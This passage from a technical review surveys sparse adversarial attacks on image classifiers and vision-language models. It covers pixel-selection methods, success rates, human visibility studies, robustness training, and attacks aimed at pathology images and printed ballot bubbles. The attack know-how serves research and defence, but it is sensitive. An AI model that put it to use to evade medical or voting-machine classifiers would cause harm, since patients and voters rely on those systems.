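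If no single change alters the label, CornerSearch ranks the changes by how far each one moved the scores towards a wrong label, and tries random combinations of the top N. It picks the change ranked i with probability

(2N − 2i + 1) / N²

With N = 100, the top-ranked change is 199 times as likely to be picked as the lowest-ranked one. CornerSearch starts with pairs of pixels and increases the number until the label changes or it reaches its limit.

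This version limits only the number of pixels. A second version adds a cap on how much any colour value can change, about 13 levels for larger photographs and 26 for very small ones. In the example above, the capped attack also altered 2.7% of the pixels, and the changes were still clearly visible. Some clashed with the surrounding colours, and in other pictures the changes fell on plain backgrounds. The third version replaces the uniform cap with a separate limit for each pixel, based on its surroundings. Croce and Hein call these limits the σ-map.

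### How the σ-map sets its limits

For each colour value, the σ-map takes the standard deviation of three neighbouring values in a row (left, centre and right) and of three in a column (above, centre and below). It keeps the smaller of the two and takes the square root:

σ = √min(σ_horizontal, σ_vertical)

In a colour picture, the attack can change a value x to

(1 + λσ) · x, with λ between −κ and κ

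where κ sets the overall strength and all values are on a scale from 0 to 1. The grid below shows one colour channel, in levels from 0 to 255.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 80 | 180 | 90 |
| Row 2 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
| Row 3 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 80 | 100 | 140 |

With κ = 0.4, the strength that Croce and Hein used for small colour photographs, three of the pixels in row 2 have these limits:

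| Pixel in row 2 | Horizontal deviation | Vertical deviation | σ | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column 2, in a flat area | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Column 3, on a straight edge | 0.222 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Column 5, in a busy area | 0.128 | 0.133 | 0.358 | 17 levels |

The flat pixel has no variation in either direction, so it can't change. The same is true of every pixel in a perfectly uniform white area, such as the blank part of a ballot. The pixel on the edge differs sharply from its neighbour on the right but matches the pixels above and below, so its smaller deviation is zero and it can't change either. The rule deliberately prevents changes there because an altered pixel would break a clean line. However, it only protects edges that run exactly horizontally or vertically. Values along a diagonal edge vary in both directions, so the σ-map allows changes there, even though a break in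 a diagonal line may be just as easy to see.

The square root raises small deviations, which gives the attack more room. A deviation of 0.01, for instance, becomes a σ of 0.1. Each pixel has a single λ for all three channels, so it becomes lighter or darker but roughly keeps its colour.

Because the formula multiplies σ by x, the limit in a colour picture also depends on the pixel's brightness. With the same σ as the busy pixel, a value of 200 could change by 29 levels and a value of 20 by only 3, while a black pixel couldn't change at all. The dark-pixel mask in MIRAGE does almost the opposite. So if σ-map changes in a colour photograph are hard to see, darkness is unlikely to be the reason. For greyscale pictures, Croce and Hein add λσ to the value instead of multiplying, which removes this bias against dark pixels.

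*IAP*, the patch attack whose altered area few participants could find, uses the same σ to place its patch. It multiplies σ by a measure of how much each location influences the model, adds up the products within each possible patch position, and selects the position with the highest total. It then changes pixels in proportion to both σ and their current value, so it also leaves very dark pixels almost unchanged.

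### The cost of hiding the changes

Croce and Hein report median pixel counts only for the version without a limit on the size of each change.

| Pictures | Pixels per picture | Success rate | Median pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 97.4% | 7 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,024 | 99.6% | 2 |
| Larger photographs (Restricted ImageNet) | 50,176 | 93.3% | 50 |

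They give no separate success rate for the capped version. For the σ-map, they measured robust accuracy on 500 small colour photographs, using a network that classified 88% of clean test images correctly. They also built a white-box version of each attack using projected gradient descent. The success rates in the table are estimates from the drop in accuracy.

| Attack | Pixels it could change | Robust accuracy | Approximate success rate |
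|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch, no limit on size | 10 | 2.2% | 98% |
| CornerSearch with the σ-map | 100 | 52.4% | 41% |
| Gradient descent, no limit on size | 10 | 7.0% | 92% |
| Gradient descent with the σ-map | 100 | 27.6% | 69% |

Hiding the changes cut CornerSearch's success rate by more than half, even with ten times as many pixels available. Croce and Hein report a 50–70% success rate for their hidden attacks, which matches the results of the gradient version. That version always uses all 100 pixels, and they found its changes easier to see than those of CornerSearch, which usually needs only a few. Reducing κ to 0.25 made the gradient version's changes less visible but also made the attack less successful. Croce and Hein judged visibility from example pictures and did not run a viewing test.

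### The 60-person study of GreedyFool

Two teams published attacks called GreedyFool in 2020. One, by Xiaoyi Dong and colleagues, uses the model's gradients. The other, by Hui Liu, Bo Zhao, Minzhi Ji and Peng Liu, is a black-box attack. It combines brightness, texture and colour channel in one measure of visibility, and the team tested it with people.

For each changed pixel, Liu and colleagues calculate

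Σ_c λ_c · P_c / SD_c

where c is red, green or blue, λ_c is the usual brightness weight for that channel, and SD_c is the standard deviation in a 3 × 3 block around the pixel. P_c measures the size of the change relative to the Chou–Li thresholds. A rise of 16 levels from mid-grey counts nearly four times as much as the same rise from level 20. The attack then favours changes that reduce the model's confidence most for the least visibility.

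Texture can easily outweigh brightness in this formula, since a deviation of 40 instead of 4 divides the result by ten. The formula also treats edges differently from the σ-map. In the grid above, the 3 × 3 block around the edge pixel has a standard deviation of 57 levels, against 36 around the busy pixel. Based on texture alone, GreedyFool would therefore choose the edge pixel, where the σ-map allows no change.

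Liu and colleagues made 150 altered images with each of three attacks. Sixty people compared the altered images with the original small photographs and had five seconds to rate each difference from 0 (none) to 10 (complete). GreedyFool had the lowest average score in all ten image categories, while the one-pixel attack, which largely ignores human vision, had the highest in most. The third attack already took texture into account, so GreedyFool's advantage over it probably has another cause, such as brightness, the colour weights or the search method. The study did not test these separately.

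GreedyFool often changed pixels by a large amount. In ten examples it altered only one or two pixels, but the largest change was at least 69 levels in seven of them and 247 in one. The low scores therefore mean only that its changes were less noticeable than the other two attacks', and many may still have been visible.

### Limiting the number and size of changes together

Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, set a limit on both the number of changes and their size. Imtiaz and colleagues published the work in a machine-learning journal in 2025. SAIF is a white-box attack that splits the perturbation into a mask s and magnitudes p, much as Fan and colleagues do. To cause any wrong answer, it solves

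maximise L(x + s · p, y), with Σs ≤ k and |p| ≤ ε

where L is the loss for the correct label y and k limits the number of colour values that change. Each entry in the mask is a weight between 0 and 1 during the search, because a strict count would make the problem much harder.

SAIF uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which approximates the loss as linear at each step. Under this approximation, the best mask has a 1 for the k colour values that would raise the loss fastest if included and a 0 for the rest, and the best magnitudes are the full ε, up or down. SAIF moves the current mask and magnitudes part of the way towards these, then recalculates the gradients. If a step doesn't improve the result, SAIF tries a shorter one. Each new point is a weighted average of points within the limits, so it stays within them without the projection step that projected gradient descent needs. The search usually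 settles after about 20 steps.

The table shows the smallest number of colour values, k, at which SAIF reached each success rate on Inception-v3, a photograph classifier. Imtiaz and colleagues tested only certain values of k, so the true minimum may be lower.

| Largest change allowed | About 90% success, any wrong label | 100% success, any wrong label | 100% success, one chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
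| 255 levels | 50 | 100 | 600 |
| 100 levels | 100 | 200 | 600 |
| 10 levels | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

The 1,000-value limit is 0.37% of the 268,203 colour values in each photograph. The paper reports this as 0.37% of pixels, but the attack alters 1.1% of the pixels if every changed value is in a different pixel. With the same limits of 1,000 values and 10 levels, SAIF succeeded on 89% of the photographs, Dong's GreedyFool on 41%, and SparseFool on 39%.

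The first column of results shows the trade-off between the number of changed values and the size of the changes. Multiplying the number of values by the largest change gives 12,750, 10,000 and 10,000 levels. The actual total for the first row must be lower, because most values reach 0 or 255 before they can change by 255 levels. Even so, SAIF seems to have needed a broadly similar total change whether it made a few large changes or many small ones.

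Imtiaz and colleagues describe the changes as slightly noticeable on plain surfaces, such as a beige couch, and negligible elsewhere. In their examples, the attack could change 400 values by up to 100 levels each, and the team did not test the results with viewers. SAIF has no rule that steers changes towards texture. It selects the values that most affect the model, which tend to lie on the main subject of the picture. When the attack made the model mistake one kind of animal for another, the changes were mainly around the face. This may make them easier to notice, since participants in the study by Sen and colleagues noticed changes around a cat's eyes at a lower strength than scattered changes.

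### Spreading the same total change more widely

Later experiments by Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, held the total change fixed while limiting the largest change to any colour value. They measured the total by L1, the sum of the absolute changes to all colour values. An attacker can reach the same L1 total with a few large changes or many small ones. For larger photographs, the L1 limit in the main tests was equivalent to 5,100 levels, enough to change 20 values by 255 levels or 1,275 values by 4.

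They measured how widely an attack spreads its changes with the formula

effective number of changed values = L1² / L2²

Changing ten values by 100 levels each gives a result of 10, while changing a hundred values by 10 levels each gives 100, even though the total change is the same.

Testing three attacks on six standard classifiers gave 18 combinations. In every one, a cap of 32 levels or less kept at least 95% of the uncapped success rate, and the median was 97%. The caps reduced the typical largest change by about 80% and nearly tripled the effective number of changed values.

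Capping changes at 4 levels reduced one attack's success rate against a photograph classifier only from 89% to 85%, while its median LPIPS and DISTS scores fell by 68% and 62%. To rule out a smaller total change as the explanation, Shirian and colleagues reran the attack without a cap but with a matching total. The median largest change was about 117 levels without the cap and 4 with it, while the effective number of values was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it. Concentrating the perturbation had therefore added little to the attack's success while making the image less like the original by these measures.

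An attacker has to apply the cap while computing the perturbation. When Shirian and colleagues clipped one attack's finished perturbation to 16 levels, the attack succeeded on only 4% of small photographs, compared with 92% when they recomputed the perturbation with the cap in place. Recomputing lets the attack use other pixels to make up for the change that clipping discards. The uncapped attacks may also have been weaker than they could have been, since one of them succeeded more often on another classifier with a cap than without.

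Models trained to resist attacks gave less consistent results. On two of them, one attack lost more than 5% of its success rate at every cap tested, including 64 levels.

*Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) describes an attack that instead concentrates more of the change on the pixels that most affect the model's output. On small photographs, the average change was about 4 levels per value, similar to that of a standard gradient attack. But the largest change was 17 levels rather than 11, and image quality was worse, with an SSIM of 0.955 rather than 0.981 and a slightly higher LPIPS. Concentrating the change can therefore reduce image quality even when the total stays almost the same.

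### BruSLe and GreedyPixel

In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared two black-box attacks that can change a pixel by any amount. BruSLe changes a fixed number of pixels, 10 in small photographs and 50 in larger ones. GreedyPixel works through the pixels one by one, starting with those that matter most to a separate model the attacker controls. For each pixel, it tries the eight combinations of raising or lowering red, green and blue by the maximum amount. It keeps the best combination only if it moves the target model closer to a wrong answer, and stops when the label changes.

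GreedyPixel needs eight queries per pixel, so the average number of queries gives an upper estimate of how many pixels it changed.

| Pictures and attack | Pixels changed | Success rate | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, BruSLe | 10 | 98.7% | 0.876 | 0.0168 |
| Small, GreedyPixel | up to about 40 | 100% | 0.964 | 0.0023 |
| Larger, BruSLe | 50 | 98.0% | 0.977 | 0.0616 |
| Larger, GreedyPixel | up to about 120 | 99.9% | 0.985 | 0.0232 |

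BruSLe changed fewer pixels but did worse on both measures. Wang, Chang and colleagues argue that its changes were more visible because of where they were placed. They say GreedyPixel concentrates on edges and textures because it takes its pixel order from a model trained to resist attacks, and such models rely more on these features. The evidence for this explanation is weak. With changes limited to 4 levels, visiting the pixels in random order raised LPIPS from 0.0002 to 0.0004 on larger photographs but lowered it from 0.0002 to 0.0001 on small ones. The team did not report the same control for unlimited changes. They also did not report how much each pixel changed, so BruSLe's changes may also have been larger.

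*XSPA* (2026) gives better evidence that placement affects these measures. It compares two attacks on vision-language models with the same budget, one confined to pixels in an X shape and the other to the pixels with the most influence on the model. The X shape had a better SSIM (0.973 against 0.961) and a better LPIPS (0.065 against 0.086), but a slightly worse PSNR. The paper describes its changes as "sparse" and does not treat the attack's success as evidence that people can't see the changes.

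Wang, Chang and colleagues also asked 30 people which altered pictures they could not tell apart from the originals. The table shows the results for larger photographs, including those for AutoAttack, a white-box attack that adds dense noise.

| Attack | Largest change | Success rate | SSIM | LPIPS | Judged invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BruSLe | unlimited | 98.0% | 0.977 | 0.0616 | 2 of 50 |
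| GreedyPixel, black-box | unlimited | 99.9% | 0.985 | 0.0232 | 20 of 50 |
| GreedyPixel, black-box | 4 levels | 60.0% | about 1 | 0.0002 | 49 of 50 |
| GreedyPixel, white-box | 4 levels | 100% | 0.997 | 0.0006 | 49 of 50 |
| AutoAttack, dense noise | 4 levels | 100% | 0.955 | 0.0343 | 38 of 50 |

The size of each change seems to have affected visibility far more than the number of pixels changed. Limiting black-box GreedyPixel to changes of 4 levels raised the maximum number of altered pixels from about 120 to about 1,640 on average, yet people judged the changes invisible in almost all of those pictures. The success rate fell to 60% because the attack often ran out of queries. Raising the limit from 20,000 queries to 400,000 increased the success rate to 99.9%.

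Changing fewer pixels still made an attack harder to see when the limit on each pixel's change was the same. White-box GreedyPixel and AutoAttack both succeeded every time with changes of at most 4 levels per pixel, but people judged AutoAttack's dense noise invisible less often than GreedyPixel's sparser changes.

SSIM and LPIPS are misleading here. By both metrics, GreedyPixel's unlimited changes are closer to the original than AutoAttack's dense noise, but people judged the dense noise invisible almost twice as often. A few strongly altered pixels have little effect on an average over the whole picture, but a viewer can spot them immediately. The counts are rough because the paper does not explain how 30 people's answers were combined into one verdict per picture and reports no results for unaltered pictures.

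In another test, GreedyPixel had white-box access and could change each pixel by at most 4 levels. It succeeded on 50% of small photographs when it could alter the most influential 10% of pixels, 90% when it could alter 30%, and 99% when it could alter half. MIRAGE's mask also covers 30% of pixels, but the darkest ones instead of the most influential.

An attacker may still prefer a few large changes when the target model has been trained to resist small ones. Against three such models, black-box GreedyPixel succeeded on 14% to 21% of pictures with changes limited to 4 levels, and on 83% to 93% with no limit. Croce and Hein similarly found that training a network on dense noise raised its accuracy from 28% to 50% against gradient descent with the σ-map, but only from 2% to 11% against unrestricted CornerSearch.

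Large changes are also easier for software to detect. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pictures caught 82% of BruSLe's pictures and 32% of unlimited GreedyPixel's. When GreedyPixel was held to the limit of 4 levels, the detector caught 8.5% of its pictures.

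## How much success remains when very few pixels change

Changing one pixel in a very small image can change a classifier's answer. Ordinary photographs are much larger, and attacks that succeed reliably on them usually change dozens or hundreds of pixels. The number also depends on how the model was trained and on whether the attacker can choose pixels freely or must keep to a fixed shape.

### One pixel in 2017

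*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) limits the attacker to changing a single pixel, which can take any colour. The attack is black-box and uses only the model's confidence scores. It starts with many random combinations of position and colour, then repeatedly mixes them and keeps the more effective ones.

Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, each with one of ten labels, such as "cat" or "ship". They attacked three networks on these photographs and one, AlexNet, on larger photographs.

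| Pictures | Pixels per picture | Share changed | Success, any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, altered copies from Kaggle | 1,024 | 0.098% | 64–73% |
| CIFAR-10, original test pictures | 1,024 | 0.098% | 23–35% |
| Larger photographs | 51,529 | 0.002% | 16% |

The paper's headline figure of about 68% is the average for the Kaggle copies, some of which are blurred, clipped or already contain stray pixels. Many of these copies must have been close to misclassification already, because changing random pixels to random colours made one network misclassify half of them. The original pictures were a harder test, because Su and colleagues used only those that the networks classified correctly and ran a shorter search.

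Allowing three pixels to change in the Kaggle copies raised the success rate on one network from 69% to 87%. The success rate for forcing one chosen wrong label rose from 20% to 41%.

A single pixel in a 32 × 32 picture is not comparable to one in the photographs Su and colleagues tested, because it makes up about 50 times as large a share of the picture. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* that each pixel carries more of the meaning in a low-resolution image. They also criticise the field for relying too much on simple benchmarks.

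Resizing increases the difference further. Su and colleagues shrank their photographs to 227 × 227 pixels before attacking them, so the model received the altered pixel directly. A 12-megapixel phone photograph has about 230 pixels for each pixel in an image of that size. If the software shrinks the photograph by averaging those pixels, a change of 255 levels in one of them becomes a change of about 1 level.

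The changed pixel is not faint either. Su and colleagues report average changes of 123 to 158 levels per colour channel. Enlarging a 32 × 32 picture to a width of 10 cm makes each pixel a square about 3 mm across.

### Brown and black pixels in pathology images

Korpihalkola, Sipola and Kokkonen, in *Color-Optimized One-Pixel Attack Against Digital Pathology Images*, tried to make the changed pixel less conspicuous. Their target was a classifier that looks for dividing cells, a possible sign of cancer, in breast-tissue images of 64 × 64 pixels. Their earlier attack had produced bright yellow pixels that were easy to spot. The new version minimises

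w₁ · (error in the model's confidence) + w₂ · (colour difference)

where the first term is the gap between the model's confidence and the value the attacker wants, and the second is the difference between the new pixel and the average of its eight neighbours. The weights w₁ and w₂ set the balance between fooling the model and matching the colour.

Korpihalkola and colleagues tried to hide dividing cells by attacking 1,771 images in which the classifier had detected such cells with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence fell to 12% or less in a tenth of the images but stayed above 67% in about four fifths. The attack therefore changed the classification for between 10% and 20% of the images. The most successful pixels were brown, with red and green values around 100 and almost no blue.

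In the other direction, the attack was meant to make normal tissue look as if it contained dividing cells. It mostly used completely black pixels next to other dark ones. None of the 2,849 attempts changed the classification, and the highest confidence reached was 43%.

The choice of black is little evidence of which colour best fools the model, so this result is only weak evidence against using darkened pixels such as these. The attack's objective did little to favour effective colours. For the median image, confidence rose by only 0.003 percentage points, and a mismatch of one level in each channel changes the combined score about 50 times as much as that gain does. In most images, the search was therefore mainly matching colours.

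Korpihalkola and colleagues assume that a pixel close to the average colour of its neighbours is hard to see. They judged the results from examples and did not run a viewing test. In one example, they thought the black pixel stood out even though its colour was close to that of its surroundings.

### Accuracy at 3 to 30 pixels

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) shows much more clearly how success grows with the number of changed pixels. It also uses CIFAR-10 and lets each changed pixel take any colour. It compares a new attack with an ensemble of three older ones, which succeeds if any of the three does.

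The table shows robust accuracy for four networks, using whichever of the ensemble and the basic version of the new attack did more damage.

| Pixels changed | Share of picture | Standard training | Trained against dense noise (L∞ limit) | Trained against dense noise (L2 limit) | Trained against sparse changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 20.6% | – | – | – |
| 5 | 0.5% | 5.7% | 44.3% | 59.6% | 71.2% |
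| 8 | 0.8% | 0.6% | – | – | – |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 22.5% | 31.3% | 57.3% |
| 15 | 1.5% | – | 9.5% | 13.2% | 45.9% |
| 20 | 2.0% | – | 4.3% | 4.7% | 34.2% |
| 30 | 2.9% | – | 0.4% | 0.0% | 19.5% |

Changing three pixels lowers the standard network's accuracy to 20.6%. A similar network gets about 94% of unaltered pictures right, so the attack succeeds on roughly 78% of the pictures the network would otherwise classify correctly. Both kinds of training against dense noise help, but they give almost no protection when 20 pixels change. The network trained against sparse changes loses accuracy much more slowly as more pixels change.

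The same evaluation tested a standard ResNet-50 on photographs of 224 × 224 pixels with 1,000 possible labels. Its accuracy was 17.2% when 20 pixels could change, 2.6% at 50 and 0.3% at 100. The 20-pixel attack needs about seven times as many pixels as the three-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 to leave a similar accuracy, but it changes only about a seventh as large a share of the picture. Neither the number nor the percentage of changed pixels is therefore enough to compare attacks on pictures of different sizes. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and classifiers make more mistakes on unaltered photographs when they have 1,000 labels to choose from.

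### Why the choice of attack affects the figures

Gradients are a good guide to faint noise but a poor one to large changes in single pixels. Let v be the change to a pixel, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, and let g be the gradient there. The gradient predicts that the model's margin, the lead of the correct label over its closest rival, will change by g · v. The error in that prediction satisfies

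|actual change − g · v| ≤ λ‖v‖² / 2

where λ limits how quickly the gradient itself can change. A pixel that changes by 8 levels in each channel has a ‖v‖² of about 0.003, while one that changes by 255 levels has a ‖v‖² of 3. The predicted effect is about 32 times as large for the bigger change, but the possible error is about 1,000 times as large.

On nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist dense noise, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was only 0.10 to 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match. The new attack therefore uses the gradient to pick candidate pixels to swap, but keeps a swap only if it reduces the margin. Without that check, accuracy on the networks tested was 9 to 29 percentage points higher.

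Weak attacks can make a defence look much better than it is. At 20 pixels, the network trained against sparse changes kept about 75% accuracy against purely gradient-based attacks, but only 35% against a random search that ignores gradients. Accuracy fell to 31.9% when an image counted as misclassified if either the ensemble or the full new attack succeeded. The accuracies in the table are therefore upper limits that a stronger attack could lower.

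### Why training against dense noise protects only partly

In adversarial training, developers attack the network throughout training and teach it to classify the altered pictures correctly. The network learns to resist the perturbations used in training. If these are dense and change no value by more than 8 levels, the training pictures never include a pixel altered by 200 levels.

A simplified linear model shows why the protection still carries over to some extent. Suppose the score for the correct label is a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values in a 32 × 32 picture, with weights w. Dense noise of 8 levels can lower the score by at most

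8 · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|)

Changing 10 pixels alters 30 colour values by up to 255 levels each, so it can lower the score by at most

255 · (the sum of |w| over those 30 values)

If all the weights have the same size, the dense noise does about 3.2 times as much damage as the sparse change, so a network that resists the noise will also resist the sparse change. But if the weights for the 10 most influential pixels are on average more than 3.2 times as large as the overall average, the sparse change can do more damage. Training against dense noise keeps the total size of the weights down without directly limiting the largest ones.

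Real networks are not linear, so training on small changes may not prepare them for very large ones. On larger photographs, training against dense noise made little difference to a ResNet-50 when 20 pixels could change. It kept 19.1% accuracy with this training and 17.2% without. XCiT, a network with a different design, kept 44.6% after training against dense noise, so the protection depends heavily on the network.

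### Training against sparse changes

Zhong and Liu developed the gradient-based attack used to train the most resistant network in the table, and describe it in *Sparse-PGD*. The attack adjusts the positions and colours of the changed pixels together, and is fast enough to run throughout training. They tested networks trained in different ways against the same ensemble of older attacks, with 20 pixels allowed to change in each CIFAR-10 picture.

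| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy with 20 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Dense noise with an L∞ limit, four networks | 85–92% | 5–7% |
| Dense noise with an L2 limit, four networks | 90–95% | 5–14% |
| Limited total change (L1), two networks | 76–81% | 17% |
| Older sparse attack, two networks | 78–90% | 2–5% |
| Zhong and Liu's sparse attack, two networks | 85–90% | 36–62% |

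Limiting the total change works better than the other two limits because it produces fairly sparse perturbations, so the network gets some training against concentrated changes. Training directly on sparse changes works only if the training attack is strong. Networks trained against the older sparse attack did worse than most of those trained against dense noise.

The better of Zhong and Liu's two networks correctly classified 61.7% of altered pictures and 89.8% of unaltered ones. Its training also penalised differences between its outputs for the original and altered versions of a picture. On larger photographs with 100 possible labels, another network trained against their attack kept 61.2% accuracy when 200 pixels could change, while a standard network had 0% accuracy.

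The protection does not extend fully to other arrangements of the same number of pixels. Zhong and Liu's better network kept only 26.7% accuracy when the changed pixels formed a single 5 × 5 patch, compared with 55.9% for a network trained against such patches.

### Fixed shapes with a limit on each change

To make sparse changes less noticeable, Zhong and Liu also tested faint changes confined to a fixed shape, at a position set by the attack. This limits both the area and the strength of the noise, but unlike MIRAGE's dark-pixel mask, the shape does not follow the brightness of the picture.

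The table shows the robust accuracy of a standard network that classified 83% of unaltered 224 × 224 photographs correctly.

| Largest change | Circle of 208 pixels (0.4%) | Letter "A" of 1,747 pixels (3.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 44.2% | 2.0% |
| 16 levels | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| 32 levels | 15.6% | 0.8% |
| 64 levels | 8.8% | 0.6% |

With the larger shape, a limit of 8 levels was enough to make the network misclassify almost every picture. The smaller shape needed much stronger changes. A mask over 30% of a picture covers more than eight times as much of it as the letter did, so a white-box attack on an undefended classifier may not need the 16 levels that MIRAGE allows, at least if any wrong label counts as success. Zhong and Liu did not test whether people could see the letter.

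### Two diagonal lines against vision-language models

*XSPA* describes an attack that changes only the pixels on two diagonal lines that form an X. In the current version, the lines cover 1,532 pixels of a 384 × 384 picture, about 1.04%. The figure in an earlier version was 1.76%, for 224 × 224 pictures. Each colour value can change by up to 64 levels.

The attacker computes the perturbation on a CLIP-type image encoder, which represents pictures and text so that they can be compared directly. The attacker then gives the altered picture to other vision-language models. The tests used 300 photographs, and GPT-4 scored the models' captions and answers.

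| Task | Models | Score on unaltered pictures | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 80 labels | 4 | 93–98% | 30–61% |
| Writing a caption | 6 | 70–79% | 12–59% |
| Answering a question | 6 | 45–68% | 14–49% |

The attack was strongest on OpenFlamingo's captions, whose score fell from 70.2% to 11.6%. But the caption scores are less reliable than the others. When GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of the same outputs, its caption scores correlated with GPT-4's at only 0.58, while the two models' scores for answers to questions agreed 93% of the time.

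Damaging a model's output is much easier than controlling it. In a further test on 214 pictures, the attack made the encoder assign the intended wrong label in 83% of cases, but the intended object never appeared in a caption, and the intended wrong answer appeared for only 4% of the pictures. An attacker who wants a web agent to click a particular button needs control over the model's output.

Using a fixed shape also lowers the success rate. When both attacks changed 1,532 pixels, the X made one encoder assign the intended label to 83.4% of pictures, compared with 94.4% for an attack on the most influential pixels. The X did better than six other fixed shapes with the same number of pixels. Moving or rotating it made little difference, but widening its lines raised the success rate sharply because they covered more pixels.

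The paper's title calls the changes imperceptible, but the evidence is weak. The reported average error over the whole picture works out to about 44 levels per changed pixel, more than twice the highest threshold on the Chou–Li curve. The changes also follow continuous lines, which people may notice more easily than scattered pixels.

Pictures altered with the X received average naturalness scores of 2.7 to 2.9 from GPT-4o, compared with 3.65 for the originals and 1.8 to 2.3 for three attacks based on light and shadow. However, the paper does not report a completed study with people, and Fazlija and colleagues found GPT-4o an unreliable substitute for human raters.

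### Small bars in random colours

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) describes a black-box attack that covers parts of a picture with small, solid bars at different angles. The attack adds the bars one at a time, then tries replacing them with more effective ones. In the main tests, each bar was 1 or 2 pixels wide. It was 24 pixels long when the goal was any wrong label and 6 pixels long when the goal was one chosen label. If none overlapped, about 21 of the longer bars would cover 1% of a 224 × 224 picture at 1 pixel wide, or 2% at 2 pixels wide.

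The table gives results on photographs that the networks originally classified correctly, with up to 10,000 queries per photograph. The average number of queries is for attacks that accept any wrong label, with each failure counted as 10,000 queries.

| Network | Nominal area | Success, any wrong label | Average queries | Success, one chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1% | 92.8% | 1,469 | 31.8% |
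| ResNet-50 | 2% | 98.4% | 796 | 43.0% |
| VGG-16 | 1% | 100% | 231 | 71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 100% | 176 | 80.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1% | 95.8% | 1,106 | 69.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 2% | 95.2% | 1,131 | 70.8% |

The area percentages are targets for the average coverage of a whole batch, not strict limits for each picture. STROKE stops adding bars when that average reaches the target or when it reaches a maximum number of bars. Pictures on which the attack succeeds early keep few bars and hold the average down, so difficult pictures can receive many more. For example, if nine pictures out of ten stopped at 0.5%, the tenth could reach 15.5% before the average reached 2%, unless it hit the maximum number of bars first. The success rates may therefore be higher than a strict limit of 1% or 2% per picture would allow.

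Placing pixels freely can be much more efficient than STROKE, which changes about 1,000 pixels at 2% coverage. In the November 2026 evaluation, random search with 10,000 queries reduced a standard ResNet-50 to 5.3% accuracy by changing 50 pixels.

In the main tests, each proposed bar had a random colour. Using only white bars lowered success at 2% from 98.4% to 95.2% on ResNet-50 and from 95.2% to 91.4% on ViT-B/16, and the attack needed more queries on both networks. Gupta and colleagues mention black as a possible fixed colour but give no results for it. About 11% of random colours are darker than grey level 64 by MIRAGE's brightness weights. The paper does not report how many dark bars the attack kept, so the experiment does not show whether dark bars work better than light ones.

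Training against dense noise did not protect two ResNet-50 networks from STROKE, which succeeded on every picture and needed fewer queries (243 and 381 on average) than against the standard network. PatchGuard, a defence designed for local changes, was more effective when combined with a suitable network, but STROKE still succeeded on 55.2% of pictures.

Gupta and colleagues say the bars resemble simple markings or scratches, but they did not test whether viewers would find them suspicious. In a preliminary test, they photographed altered pictures with a phone from a fixed distance of 20 cm. The success rate fell from 99% for the digital files to 46% for the photographs.

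## Printed ballots: sparse and dense changes on white paper

A perturbation on paper has to remain effective after the page is printed, scanned and straightened by software. Changes are hard to hide on a ballot because most of the page is white, with few dark areas to mask them. Voters in most of the United States fill in small ovals, called bubbles, and a machine classifies each one as blank or marked.

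In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), Mahmood, Verma and colleagues trained models to make this decision and attacked them with dense noise. To their knowledge, no voting machine uses these models. In March 2026, the same group published a follow-up that compared six kinds of perturbation on 144,000 printed examples.

The follow-up used four models. The simplest, a linear support vector machine (SVM), multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds the results. VGG-16 and ResNet-20 are convolutional networks, which combine small local patterns, and CaiT is a transformer, which relates patches of the picture to one another. The pictures come from Connecticut ballots and are available in the UConn Voter Center's *Voting Bubbles with Marginal Marks* (2026). Besides blank and filled bubbles, the models trained on synthetic check marks, crosses, scribbles and the small dots a resting pen leaves.

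Each picture has 40 × 50 pixels. At 200 dots per inch, a pixel is about 0.13 mm wide on paper and the whole picture measures about 5 × 6 mm.

### Six limits and a panel of six

Three of the six attacks can change every pixel. One limits the largest change (L∞), another limits the overall energy (L2), and the third limits the total change (L1). The other three are sparse. One changes a set number of pixels by any amount (L0), another changes 20 pixels by a capped amount, and the last combines L0 with the σ-map, which bases each pixel's limit on the variation around it. Pure white paper can only get darker, so all six attacks mostly darken pixels on the blank parts of a ballot.

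Six US election security experts each looked at printed examples of every attack on all four models. For each attack and model, they picked the strongest setting they considered imperceptible. The researchers then used the most common of the 24 choices for each attack.

| Kind | Setting chosen | Judgments for it | Largest total change it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 16 levels | 10 of 24 | 32,000 levels |
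| L2 | 2 (about 11 levels if spread evenly) | 11 of 24 | 22,800 levels |
| L1 | 20 (equal to 20 pixels going from white to black) | 11 of 24 | 5,100 levels |
| L0 | 1 pixel | 12 of 24 | 255 levels |
| L0 with a cap | 20 pixels, 64 levels each | 18 of 24 | 1,280 levels |
| L0 with the σ-map | 1 pixel | 11 of 24 | 255 levels |

The researchers call this majority voting, but a majority of the experts chose the same setting only for the capped attack. The choices also varied by model. No expert accepted dense noise above 8 levels for CaiT, so the 16-level setting is stronger than any of them considered imperceptible there. Mahmood and colleagues had already noticed visible artefacts in noise computed for CaiT.

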